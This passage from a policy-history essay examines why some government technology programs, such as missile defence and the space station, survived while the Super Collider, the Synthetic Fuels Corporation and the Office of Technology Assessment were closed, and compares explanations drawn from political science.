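Supporters of missile defense have a simpler explanation, which is that the program survived because it adapted to a new threat. This explanation fits theater defense well. During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and one killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks. The existing Patriot interceptors could not protect a wide area. After the war, politicians across nearly the whole political spectrum supported better defenses for troops abroad, and Aspin's priorities reflected that support.

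The threat to American territory is a weaker explanation for the 1990s. In 1993 US intelligence agencies counted seven countries with missiles that could reach the United States: Russia, China, Britain, France, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The last three gave up their missiles by the end of 1996, so the number was falling while Congress was adding money. In 1995 the agencies predicted that no additional country would be able to threaten the 48 contiguous states for at least fifteen years.

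Republicans disputed the estimate, and in 1998 a commission under Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could build such a missile within about five years of deciding to do so, perhaps without the United States knowing. A month later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which helps explain why so many Democrats voted for the 1999 Act. But North Korea did not test a missile of intercontinental range until 2017, so the 1995 estimate held up. The commission's warning is harder to judge, because the five years start from North Korea's decision to build the missile, and nobody outside the country knows when that was.

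Supporters can reply that a defence takes longer to build than a missile. In 1991 Congress set the goal of a first site, and the Pentagon fielded interceptors thirteen years later. On that timetable, waiting for proof of a threat would have left the country undefended for years. This is a reasonable argument for building early, but it depends on forecasts of the threat, and politicians chose the forecasts that suited their party. Much of the need for a national missile defence arose only after the case for it had been made.

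### Golden Dome

Donald Trump revived the broad version of the goal a week into his second term. His executive order of 27 January 2025, "The Iron Dome for America", called for a defence against missile attacks from major powers as well as rogue states. He soon renamed the project Golden Dome. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and be complete within three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

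The plan also revived interceptors in orbit, which are expensive for the same reason they were in the days of Brilliant Pebbles. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth constantly, so only a few are near a given launch site during the minutes when a missile's engines burn, and a defender has to buy many more to keep some always in range. An American Physical Society panel revisited the subject in 2025 and estimated that stopping a single modern solid-fuelled missile could require at least 1,600 interceptors, Wilkins (2026) reports in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*.

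In May 2026, CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system meeting the executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, 60 percent of it for space-based interceptors. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), CBO expected a large Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm even that system. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, estimates $185 billion over ten years and says that outside analysts did not understand his design. CBO had worked from the order because the Pentagon had not released a design, and CBO staff received their first briefing only in late September, five days before a Senate hearing.

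Much of the gap between the estimates probably reflects different aims. On 17 September Guetlein said that Golden Dome's priority was to defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on national leaders. Less than twenty months after Trump's order, the working goal was again roughly that of GPALS. At the hearing Senator Angus King concluded that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected (Novelly, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, 2026).

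The Pentagon plans a first stage by 2028, which would mostly connect existing defences, and a second by 2035 with newer technology. The plan still includes space-based interceptors, which contractors are for now competing to develop. Twelve contractors passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. The Space Force expects to pay $3.2 billion in prizes before anyone decides whether to build a full constellation.

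Golden Dome's funding is less secure than the Missile Defense Agency's. So far it has come entirely through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority instead of the sixty votes most bills need. Congress approved $24.4 billion that way in 2025. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for another $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million through the normal annual bill. Guetlein warned in August that the program was in danger if Congress could not agree on its funding, and in September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that a second reconciliation bill was unlikely.

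In November, Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion more for Golden Dome through the regular appropriations bill, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). They would put the money in two existing budget lines and abolish the separate Golden Dome lines, arguing that long-term needs belong in the regular accounts. They also want an independent cost estimate. Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said that same week that the program had already committed all its 2025 money to contracts and that operating under a continuing resolution was not a concern. The White House seems more concerned. On 23 November it sent Congress funding requests for the next continuing resolution, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections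 Needed* puts the Golden Dome request at $5 billion.

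## Why did Congress close the Super Collider, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation and the Office of Technology Assessment?

Congress kept missile defence going but closed three other technology programs. In 1985 it abolished the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which subsidised companies that made fuel from coal and shale, after weaker oil prices undermined the program. In 1993 it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, because its costs were rising and its base of support was narrow. In 1995 it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, a small staff of experts who advised Congress, after a change of majority weakened the office's position.

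### A collider designed to outdo Europe

A particle accelerator drives particles to nearly the speed of light and makes them collide, so that physicists can study what comes out. In 1983 American physicists proposed the Super Collider, an accelerator with a circular tunnel 52 miles long. Beams of protons would collide in it at 40 trillion electron volts (TeV), more than twenty times the energy that the country's best machine could reach. The physicists hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle whose discovery would confirm the leading theory of why other particles have mass.

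Physicists had been able to ask for large sums since 1945, when the atomic bomb tied their field to national security. Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC*, compares particle research during the Cold War to an insurance policy. If the field ever produced another discovery of military importance, the United States would have it before the Soviet Union. The collider's supporters also worried about CERN, the European laboratory on the French-Swiss border, which seemed to be taking the lead in particle physics. Reagan approved the project in January 1987.

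Rivalry with CERN helped set the size of the Super Collider. CERN could eventually reach about 14 TeV in a tunnel it was already building, so an American collider of 20 TeV would have had too small a lead. Riordan (2016), a physicist and historian, argues that the project's backers presented 40 TeV as a scientific necessity when it was mainly a political choice. In late 1989 it became clear that the collider would need about $2 billion more to be sure of reaching its planned collision rate. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, suggested saving hundreds of millions of dollars by lowering the energy to 35 TeV, but an advisory panel voted unanimously to keep it at 40 TeV.

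### Rising costs and missing partners

The Super Collider's estimated cost nearly doubled between 1989 and 1993, while the House went from strongly supporting the project to strongly opposing it. The figures below come from Kevles and Riordan, except the 1991 vote, which comes from the American Physical Society's history *October 1993*.

| House vote | Cost estimate at the time | Members for the collider | Members against |
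|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, on starting construction | $5.9 billion | 331 | 92 |
| 1991, on cancelling | $8.2 billion | 251 | 165 |
| June 1992, on cancelling | $8.2 billion | 181 | 232 |
| June 1993, on cancelling | Almost $11 billion | 150 | 280 |
| October 1993, on a final bill that funded it in full | Almost $11 billion | 143 | 282 |

The annual budget process caused part of the increase in the Super Collider's cost. Congress usually gave the project less than its managers needed, which delayed the work and raised the total cost. Clinton's first budget extended construction by another three years, which cut the yearly cost but raised the total to almost $11 billion.

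Poor bookkeeping made the increases harder to defend. The project lacked a proper system for tracking costs and schedules until 1992, although the Pentagon already required one for its own large projects. By the time managers had it running, the collider had a reputation in Congress for being out of control.

The Reagan and Bush administrations had promised that non-federal sources would pay a third of the Super Collider's construction cost, or $2.7 billion at the 1990 price. Texas offered $1 billion. The plan relied on foreign governments, mainly Japan's, for the other $1.7 billion, but by 1992 the only foreign pledge was $50 million in goods and services from India.

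Other governments had little reason to pay for a machine whose stated purpose was to restore American leadership. In early 1993 Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, drafted a letter asking Japan's prime minister for $1 billion. Riordan found memos in Clinton's presidential library in which White House aides, including science adviser John Gibbons, advised against sending it. National Security Council officials feared the letter would make the collider look more important to Washington than Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent it. Riordan thinks a Japanese contribution might have saved the project, but Kevles points out that members of Congress wanted foreign money without giving up any jobs or control of new technology. Japan would probably have asked for some of both.

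### Why the House turned against it

Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, the collider's main defender in the Senate, blamed its defeat on new House members who had promised to cut spending. In October 1993 the newcomers voted against the collider by 81 to 32. But returning members also voted against it, by 200 to 111, so it would have lost even without the newcomers' votes.

Kevles gives more weight to the end of the Cold War. Once the Soviet Union was gone, supporters could no longer defend particle physics as a matter of national security, and the collider had to compete with all other federal spending. Dave Durenberger, a Republican senator from Minnesota, said he would have kept funding it if the United States still faced a rival like the Soviet Union and the project made the country safer. Kevles's explanation fits the dates, but so do others, because the cost estimate also rose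 sharply and Congress imposed new spending limits between late 1989 and the end of 1991.

A 1990 law capped the part of the budget that Congress sets each year and barred Congress from moving defence savings to civilian programs. Money for the collider could therefore come at the expense of other research, which set scientists against one another. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solid materials, told Congress that his field had produced far more practical benefit per dollar. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a leader of the physicists' 1987 study of beam weapons, testified that medical scanners owed little to accelerators, though some supporters had credited accelerator research with making them possible.

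The collider also had too few beneficiaries. More than half the states took steps to bid for the site in 1987, but only Texas could win. By 1991 scientists at 90 universities in about 30 states had received research money from the project, but the much larger construction and equipment contracts went mostly to five states, with Texas getting the biggest share. Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat who led the effort to cancel it, told the House that most states would pay far more than they got back. *Issues that pushed the SSC's demise* (Riordan, 2017) describes the vote as a contest between northern industrial states and the South more than between parties.

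The House approved construction by 331 to 92 the year after the choice of Texas was announced, so the choice did not end the project by itself. It mattered later, when money became scarce and most members had no local reason to protect the collider.

The Senate voted 57 to 42 against cancelling the Super Collider in September 1993, and negotiators from the two chambers put full funding into the final energy bill, but the House sent the bill back. The collider's $640 million then went to closing it down, according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993). The project had spent about $2 billion, some of it from Texas, and had dug about 15 miles of tunnel.

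### The space station, saved by one vote

The House voted 280 to 150 to cancel the collider on 24 June 1993. The day before, it had voted 216 to 215 to keep the space station, although the station also dated from Reagan's Cold War years and its estimated cost had grown proportionally more than the collider's.

| | Super Collider | Space station |
|---|---|---|
| Cost estimate | $5.9 billion in 1989, almost $11 billion in 1993 | $8 billion in 1984, more than $35 billion before a cheaper redesign |
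| Spent by mid-1993 | About $2 billion | Nearly $9 billion |
| Foreign partners | $50 million pledged by India | Japan, Canada and the European Space Agency |
| Main contracts | Mostly in five states | Alabama, Florida, Texas and California, with many smaller firms elsewhere |
| Clinton administration | Lukewarm support | Intense lobbying by the vice president and NASA's administrator |

The space station figures come from the Los Angeles Times article *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993), except those on money already spent and foreign partners, which come from the newspaper's *Imperiled Space Station Puts NASA at Crossroads*.

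Handberg (2001) argues in *Congress, Constituency, And Jobs* that the space station survived mainly because NASA built national support by spreading its contracts around the country. Members of Congress, by contrast, saw the collider as a Texan project. A spokesman for the collider made the same comparison in autumn 1993 in *Looking Back* (AIP, 1993), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics. He said the collider was big enough to be noticed but did not support enough jobs around the country to protect it.

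The roll call only partly supports this explanation. Members from Alabama, Florida and Texas backed the station almost unanimously, but 18 of California's 52 members voted against it, although the project employed more than 4,000 people there. Anthony Beilenson, a Los Angeles Democrat with many station workers in his district, called it an unwise use of taxes. The vote was also so close that one member changing sides would have reversed it. Local jobs improved the station's chances, but 100 calls from NASA's administrator may have mattered as much in that vote.

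The one-vote margin, the best-known fact about the station's survival, was on an authorization bill, which set spending limits for several years. AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) reports that the station won the appropriation vote five days later by 220 to 196, an unexpectedly wide margin, partly because some members were absent that Monday. If the station had lost the first vote, Congress could still have funded it, although its supporters would have had a harder time.

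A year later the vote was 278 to 155. AIP (1994) attributed the improvement to the redesign, lower costs and a new agreement to build the station with Russia. The Russian agreement gave the station a purpose suited to the 1990s. The collider never gained one. Its backers had presented it as a way to lead Europe, which made it hard to present later as a joint project with Europe.

### The physics moved to Europe

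CERN finished the Large Hadron Collider despite a cost overrun of more than 40 percent. *Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history of the Super Collider by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, attributes this partly to engineers who had worked together for decades and reused an existing tunnel. CERN also answered to a council of science ministries that settled most disputes by consensus, so the project faced no yearly vote on whether to continue. Before approving the machine in 1996, the council obtained commitments from countries outside CERN, including the United States. The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 while running at about half its designed energy.

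Riordan and colleagues believe that a smaller machine at Fermilab, the existing Illinois laboratory, would have survived the budget cuts and found the Higgs boson first. That is plausible, because a project costing less than $1 billion could have passed as an upgrade. But they concede that no administration could have given Fermilab a $5 billion project without letting other states compete. The collider won early support because it was so ambitious, but that ambition also made the cheaper site politically impossible.

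The 1993 vote ended the Super Collider's organisation and budget, but American particle physicists continued some of the research at another government's facilities. Many younger researchers fared worse. Kevles describes hundreds of applicants for single university posts and theorists leaving for Wall Street.

### A corporation built on rising oil prices

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980, after the second steep rise in oil prices in six years. The corporation offered private companies loans, loan guarantees and guaranteed prices to make fuel from coal, oil shale or tar sands. The law set a goal of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992.

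Hans Landsberg, of the research institute Resources for the Future, thought the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's first production goal was wholly unrealistic. He wrote in Resources' *The Death of Synfuels* that a single plant making 50,000 barrels a day would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. The goal required ten such plants within seven years, and nobody had yet built one. He thought Congress should have asked the corporation to learn which methods worked.

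The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's planned budget was $88 billion, but most of it depended on later decisions. According to Rothberg's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy* (1983), Congress authorized $20 billion for the first stage and made about $17.5 billion available. The table shows the corporation's funding alongside the average price that American refiners paid for crude oil, taken from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Crude Oil Refiner Acquisition Costs, 1968-2011* (2012).

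| Year | Oil price per barrel | In 2005 dollars | The corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $28.07 | $58.73 | Congress creates it, with up to $88 billion planned |
| 1981 | $35.24 | $67.42 | |
| 1982 | $31.87 | $57.47 | Companies begin to withdraw their projects |
| 1983 | $28.99 | $50.28 | |
| 1984 | $28.63 | $47.86 | Congress takes back $7.2 billion |
| 1985 | $26.75 | $43.41 | Congress votes in December to abolish it and cancels the remaining funds |
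| 1986 | $14.55 | $23.10 | It closes in April |

Synthetic fuel projects depended on oil prices continuing to rise. When prices began to slip in 1982, companies lowered their forecasts and dropped their projects, which left the Synthetic Fuels Corporation with little to fund. Most of the collapse in oil prices came after Congress voted to abolish the corporation in December 1985, so the collapse did not cause the abolition. At the time of the vote, oil was about a quarter cheaper than in 1981, or about a third cheaper after inflation.

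It also lost its political sponsors within months. Reagan, who won the 1980 election, opposed government involvement in markets and put Edward Noble in charge of the corporation. According to *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (Rudolph, 2025), Noble had promised during a failed Senate campaign to dismantle it. The large oil companies stayed away because they did not want to share ownership of any discoveries, and the smaller ones that applied could not build plants of the size Congress wanted.

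By 1984 the corporation had awarded contracts for two projects, according to the audit *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*. Together they would produce 9,500 barrels a day, about 2 percent of the goal for 1987. The following spring the Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* said it was widely seen as "an agency without a mission". Because so few companies had contracts, few had a reason to defend the corporation, whereas the collider at least had support from Texas.

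The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's founding law allowed a president to close it early, but "in no event prior to September 1992". That restriction applied only to presidents, so Congress could close the corporation sooner by passing another law. It closed on 18 April 1986, more than six years before the earliest date the founding law allowed.

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's contracts outlasted it. According to the U.S. Code (2016), the closing law moved them to the Treasury, barred the Treasury from transferring them to any other department, and kept the corporation's advisory committee to help. Congress was still amending these arrangements in 1990. Congress also gave the Energy Department $400 million for a three-year program on burning coal more cleanly.

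Landsberg warned in 1986 that abolishing the Synthetic Fuels Corporation might prove unwise because oil would eventually become expensive again. It did, but the average price, adjusted for inflation, did not pass its 1981 level until 2008. The research program Landsberg wanted could have used those years, but plants built to meet the 1987 goal would have lost money for most of that time.

### An office that cost $22 million a year

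Demand for the Office of Technology Assessment's work never collapsed. Congress established the office with the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 to give members advice on technology from outside the president's agencies, and it began work in 1974. By the 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million, roughly 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself. In just over two decades it published some 750 reports and papers on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

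Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) focuses on how the Office of Technology Assessment stayed neutral. Bimber argues that the office had an incentive not to take sides, although political scientists often expect experts who work for politicians to end up serving one side. It served committees on which both parties sat and answered to a board of six Democrats and six Republicans, so it would have lost support by favoring either party. Its reports therefore set out options and their consequences, and usually left the choice to members of Congress.

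Despite the office's neutrality, some conservatives resented a 1984 paper for it in which the physicist Ashton Carter judged the prospect of a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles too remote to guide policy. They were not reassured when the office's former director, John Gibbons, joined the Clinton administration as science adviser. Other critics pointed out that a major report could take two years, by which time Congress might already have voted, and that members could also get advice from the National Academies, the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office.

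Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment replied that no other body combined technical depth with an understanding of what Congress needed. They also argued that the office paid for itself, and cited its early doubts about the synthetic fuels program as an example of advice that had saved money. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman from New York, tried to preserve a smaller version of the office.

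The decisive event for the Office of Technology Assessment was the election of November 1994, which gave Republicans control of both chambers for the first time in forty years. They had promised to shrink the government and wanted to begin with Congress. They cut House committee staff by a third and the General Accounting Office by about a quarter over two years. They closed only one of Congress's four support agencies, the Office of Technology Assessment. It was small enough to close completely, which showed their commitment more clearly than another percentage cut would have, and it had no contractors or home state to object. The General Accounting Office, by contrast, had thousands of employees and legal duties that the rest of the government depended on.

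Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment by giving it no money in the fiscal 1996 spending bill beyond the cost of winding up. The office closed at the end of September 1995.

### A law with no money behind it

Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act. The U.S. Code still provides for the Office of Technology Assessment, its mandate and its board, but the office has had no staff for more than thirty years. By contrast, the Treasury continued to administer the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's contracts for years after the Code's editors dropped the sections that founded it.

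Lewis found that agencies with a basis in statute face a lower risk of being closed, but a statute offers little protection against Congress itself. Congress can pass a new law, as it did with the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, or provide no money, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. Even if a law codified the government's AI center, the center's budget would still depend on a separate vote each year.

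An unrepealed statute makes revival easier, because supporters need only an appropriation. Members of the House have tried several times to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2018 the House voted down an amendment to restart it, and in 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for it. The Senate did not agree, and the final spending law left the money out.

By then another agency had taken over much of the work. In 2002, at Congress's request, the General Accounting Office (renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004) published a trial technology assessment on the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints, at the border. In 2019 it formed a team for science and technology assessment. This weakened the case for reviving the old office, since members who want a technology assessment can now ask an agency that already has a budget.

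## What do the programs that lasted have in common?

A program's survival evidently doesn't depend on having its own law. The Office of Technology Assessment still has its statute, but no staff or money. The American missile-defence program, which a defense secretary set up by order, has continued for almost 35 years since the Soviet Union collapsed. The table below shows what became of nine programs.

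| Program | Organisation | Budget | Mandate | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | NASA continued | NASA's fell by two-thirds after inflation | Replaced by the Space Shuttle | Moon flights stopped in 1972 |
| Fifth Generation | Closed in 1995 | Ended | Ended | Mostly stopped |
| Alvey | Became part of a department | Cut sharply | Narrowed to filling gaps in ESPRIT | Continued partly under ESPRIT |
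| ESPRIT | Merged into a wider program in 1998 | More than doubled in its second phase | Renewed | Continued |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Continues under another name | Fell by a third, then passed its old peak | Changed to limited attacks | Beam weapons ended, interceptors continued |
| Space station | Continued | Continued | Widened to include Russia | Continued |
| Super Collider | Closed after the 1993 vote | Went to closing it down | Ended | Moved to CERN |
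| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Closed in 1986 | Cancelled | Ended | Treasury took over its contracts |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Closed in 1995 | Ended | Still in law | Another agency took up much of it |

The next table lists conditions that might explain these outcomes.

| Program | How the rationale ran out | Legal basis | Spread of money | Organised defenders | New reason available | Cost growth | Fixed end date |
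|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Goal reached | NASA's founding law | Many states | Contractors, NASA centers | The Shuttle, for NASA only | Within first estimate | Landing within the decade |
| Fifth Generation | Ordinary computers caught up | Ministry decision | One main laboratory | Few | None | Little | Ten years, then extended |
| Alvey | It still held | Ministerial decision | About 200 projects | Firms that could turn to ESPRIT | Not needed | Little | Five years |
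| ESPRIT | It still held | Agreement among governments | All member countries | Firms, European Commission | Not needed | Agreed increases | Renewable phases |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Soviet Union dissolved | Executive order, later statutes | Many contractors | Republicans, contractors | Limited attacks | No single estimate | None |
| Space station | Cold War ended | Yearly funding through NASA | Many states | Contractors, foreign partners | Cooperation with Russia | $8 billion to over $35 billion | None |
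| Super Collider | Cold War ended | Yearly funding through the Energy Department | Mostly five states | Texas, particle physicists | None | $5.9 billion to almost $11 billion | None |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Oil prices fell | Its own law | Two projects by 1984 | Almost none | Cleaner coal, given to another department | Little | Not before 1992 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | It still held | Its own law | One office | Some members of Congress | Not needed | None | None |

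Losing the original rationale does not reliably explain which programs closed. Alvey and the Office of Technology Assessment closed while their rationales still held, and the space station outlasted its Cold War rationale. Cost growth does not distinguish the programs that lasted either, since the station survived the steepest increase in the table.

### Spending that creates its own defenders

The best-known explanation is that large programs last because their contractors defend them. In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) examined six American programs: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. "Pork barrel" is American slang for spending that politicians value mainly for the jobs it brings to their districts.

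In an interview with Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen said that only the satellites had proved worthwhile when the economists compared costs with benefits. She also counted solar cells as a technical success. She considered the other four programs failures because the government learned that they probably would not work and did not change course. She did not fault them for lacking commercial products, since research is a way of finding out whether something works.

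The breeder reactor is her clearest example. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, which seemed valuable in the 1960s, when electricity demand was growing fast, uranium looked scarce and the ordinary reactor industry was booming. By 1975 none of those conditions held. The government still spent another eight years trying to build a demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, with subcontracts all over the country. As the plant's estimated cost rose, officials cut smaller-scale breeder research to pay for it.

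Cohen thought scientists understood that small projects were easy to cut, and that they could make a project more stable by making it so big that it "becomes a monster in its own right". The Shuttle's overruns took money from space science. If she is right, political support protects construction better than research, and a program can keep its organisation and budget by sacrificing its most useful work.

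The space station, with its widely spread jobs, fits this explanation. Apollo does not, since it employed contractors across the country and NASA still stopped ordering its rockets before the first landing. Cohen herself noted that funding for alternative energy "dropped like a rock" when oil became cheap. Local spending seems to delay the end of a large construction project more reliably than it renews one.

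The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean energy, largely through tax credits. Its supporters deliberately relied on the same mechanism, hoping that factories in Republican districts would give Republicans a reason to keep the law. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate* estimated that those districts were due to receive 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might resist full repeal.

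On 4 July 2025, Trump signed a law scaling back the credits. The Spokesman-Review reported that 17 of the 20 districts due the most investment from a manufacturing credit had Republican members, all of whom voted for the cuts. CSIS judged the law close to a full repeal of the credits for wind and solar power.

*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) found that support for renewable energy policies rose more in areas that gained more investment through the Act's bonus credits, especially among Republicans. But residents did not necessarily connect a new factory with the law behind it. In surveys of more than 5,000 people in 2024, 49 percent gave their governor at least some credit for clean-energy projects and 41 percent gave some to President Biden (DeSmith, *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*). People who lived near a project were no more likely to credit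 Biden.

Party loyalty also outweighed local interests in the vote on the 2025 law, but it did not always do so. In a 2023 House vote on solar tariffs, 12 Democrats and 8 Republicans broke with their parties. CSIS found that each solar factory in a Democrat's district more than doubled the likelihood that the member would vote for the tariffs, which protected such factories from imports. Members could defect on that bill without endangering anything else, whereas the 2025 law carried most of the president's domestic agenda. The space station also had its own vote, which probably gave local jobs more weight.

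### What outsiders have invested

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the ways an existing policy changes later politics. Eric Patashnik, whose *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows major reforms after their enactment, told the Niskanen Center that policies last longer when they lead firms or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse and depend on the policy continuing. It also helps if a reform weakens its opponents' institutions.

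This differs from Cohen and Noll's explanation. A contractor wants the next payment, while someone who has bought equipment or reorganised a business around a program would lose money if it ended, even if it had never paid them.

Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* describes several ways in which feedback fails to develop. One is spreading the money too thinly. Wide distribution helps a program only if each place gets enough that it would miss the money. The Model Cities program of the 1960s was supposed to concentrate aid on about a dozen poor cities, but by the time Congress passed it, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same total sum. No city received enough to make the program worth fighting for, and a few years later the government folded it into another source of funds.

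Delay in paying benefits is another danger. Social Security, the American pension system, began collecting taxes in 1937 but planned to pay no regular pensions until 1942. Its supporters feared for its survival, and in 1939 Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and made them more generous.

One theory is that programs last when outsiders come to depend on them, and ESPRIT fits it. Companies and universities built research partnerships across borders to qualify for its grants, and these would have been hard to sustain without it. The Fifth Generation project, which did not last, also fits, because its main software ran properly only on machines that few outsiders owned. The Super Collider fits badly, because it was cancelled even though Texas had already put its own money into it. Missile defence is also an exception, because it survived the early 1990s before any outside user depended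 on a system it had built.

### Protection from the president

A third explanation is institutional design. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) used his records of agencies created since 1946 to test whether those that Congress had shielded from the president lasted longer. Congress can shield an agency by giving its leaders fixed terms, requiring a balance of parties among them, or exempting its budget request from the usual White House review.

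Lewis argues that presidents pull agencies towards their own preferences, which can change sharply at an election, while the preferences of the middle of Congress change more slowly. An agency shielded from presidential control therefore tends to stay near what most members want, so they have less reason to abolish it. Lewis assumed this link because no measure of policy covered all the agencies.

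His estimates fit the expected pattern of survival. Agencies exempt from White House budget review had close to a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 percent for others. A party-balance rule more than doubled the chance. Fixed terms raised the chance from about 25 to 35 percent, although that result was only marginally significant.

With other features held constant, agencies under a single administrator were about three times as likely to last fifty years as those under a commission. Lewis suggests that commissions are easier targets because they have a reputation for being slow and inefficient. Commissions were more durable than other agencies only when they had fixed terms and party balance.

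The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, fits Lewis's argument because it has a party-balance rule and has operated since the 1960s. But his list of agencies outside ordinary budget review also includes the Synthetic Fuels Corporation and the Office of Technology Assessment, both of which Congress closed. Missile defence had none of these protections and lasted. Insulation helps protect a program from a hostile president but, like a statute, does little to protect it from Congress.

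Such protection also depends on courts enforcing it, and Trump has dismissed several officials with fixed terms since 2025.

Budget and mandate mattered in a separate study of 142 independent agencies, which sit outside the cabinet departments. *Does organizational adaptation really matter* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) found that agencies in the smallest quarter by budget had more than three times the risk of termination of larger ones. Agencies founded with an expiry date or a limited task had two and a half to three times the risk of others. The Office of Technology Assessment fits the finding on budgets, and Alvey fits the one on limited mandates. ESPRIT had a fixed term, but governments renewed it several times.

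### Changing the mission too early

Whether an agency changed its mission had no significant overall effect on its survival, according to a study by Boin and colleagues of the same 142 agencies from 1933 to 2011. To test the common advice that organisations should adapt before they have to, they counted every purpose added to or removed from each agency's entry in the official government directory from one year to the next. On average an agency made a minor change every five years and a major one every twenty, but 42 agencies never changed their stated purposes.

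The risk of termination depended heavily on whether an agency changed its mission before or after a new law affecting it. Agencies that rewrote their mission one year before such a law had about seven times the usual risk, and those that did so two years before had four times. A change two years after the law reduced the risk by almost 90 percent. The researchers concluded that agencies are better off waiting for politicians' instructions.

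The size of these effects is uncertain because agencies changed their mission a year ahead of a law only roughly fifty times, in about 1 percent of nearly 4,900 yearly observations. The change may also be a symptom of trouble, since an agency losing support has reason to look for a new purpose, and Congress has reason to legislate about the agency. Boin and colleagues did not measure political support directly.

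NASA, one of the 142 agencies in the study, broadly fits the study's conclusion, as it turned to the Shuttle only after Nixon had refused its Mars plans. Missile defence is harder to reconcile with that conclusion. The study left out bodies inside cabinet departments, but it found that agencies whose mission changed in the same year as a new law had up to nine times the usual risk of termination. By that measure the missile defence program took a serious risk, because its mission changed in January 1991 and Congress passed a new law that December.

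This may be because the study dates each change against laws, which doesn't show whether an agency acted on its own initiative or followed a president's orders. Presidents chose the new purpose for both NASA and missile defence, and Congress then wrote part of the missile-defence mission into law. Early change may be dangerous mainly when no powerful politician has asked for it. Nobody has tested this on a larger set of agencies.

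### Winning the vote and lasting afterwards

The compromises that get a program approved can weaken it later. The legal scholar Gabriel Scheffler calls these "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs". His example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, whose drafters had to limit its cost, reduce opposition from interest groups and reassure people who already had insurance. Scheffler argues that these compromises helped the law pass but left it with less public support and more exposed to lawsuits. Congress later repealed several taxes meant to pay for it and never funded a commission it had created to plan the health workforce.

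Scheffler studied social programs, but the technology cases contain similar bargains. The promise of foreign money probably helped the Super Collider win approval, but AIP reports that opponents later repeatedly cited the lack of foreign contributions. The Fifth Generation project's 1,000-processor target also became a burden, and Kennedy's deadline protected Apollo only until the landing.

A bargain can also make a law last by requiring little of anyone. The National Missile Defense Act, for example, set no deployment date and provided no money.

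Support from both parties appears to help. Patashnik, citing work by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, told the Niskanen Center that a law backed by the whole majority party and nobody else is more likely to face repeal than one backed by half of each party. But a party with a narrow majority may have to pass a law alone or not at all.

### A new reason and someone to adopt it

Among the programs that lost their original rationale, survival correlates most closely with the availability of a new one. NASA had the Shuttle, missile defence had a different enemy to counter, and the space station became a joint project with Russia. The Super Collider and the Fifth Generation project had no comparable new rationale.

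The match partly reflects hindsight, because any organisation that survives can state some purpose. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation shows that an idea alone is not enough to keep an organisation alive, since Congress was willing to fund related work on cleaner coal but gave that work to the Energy Department.

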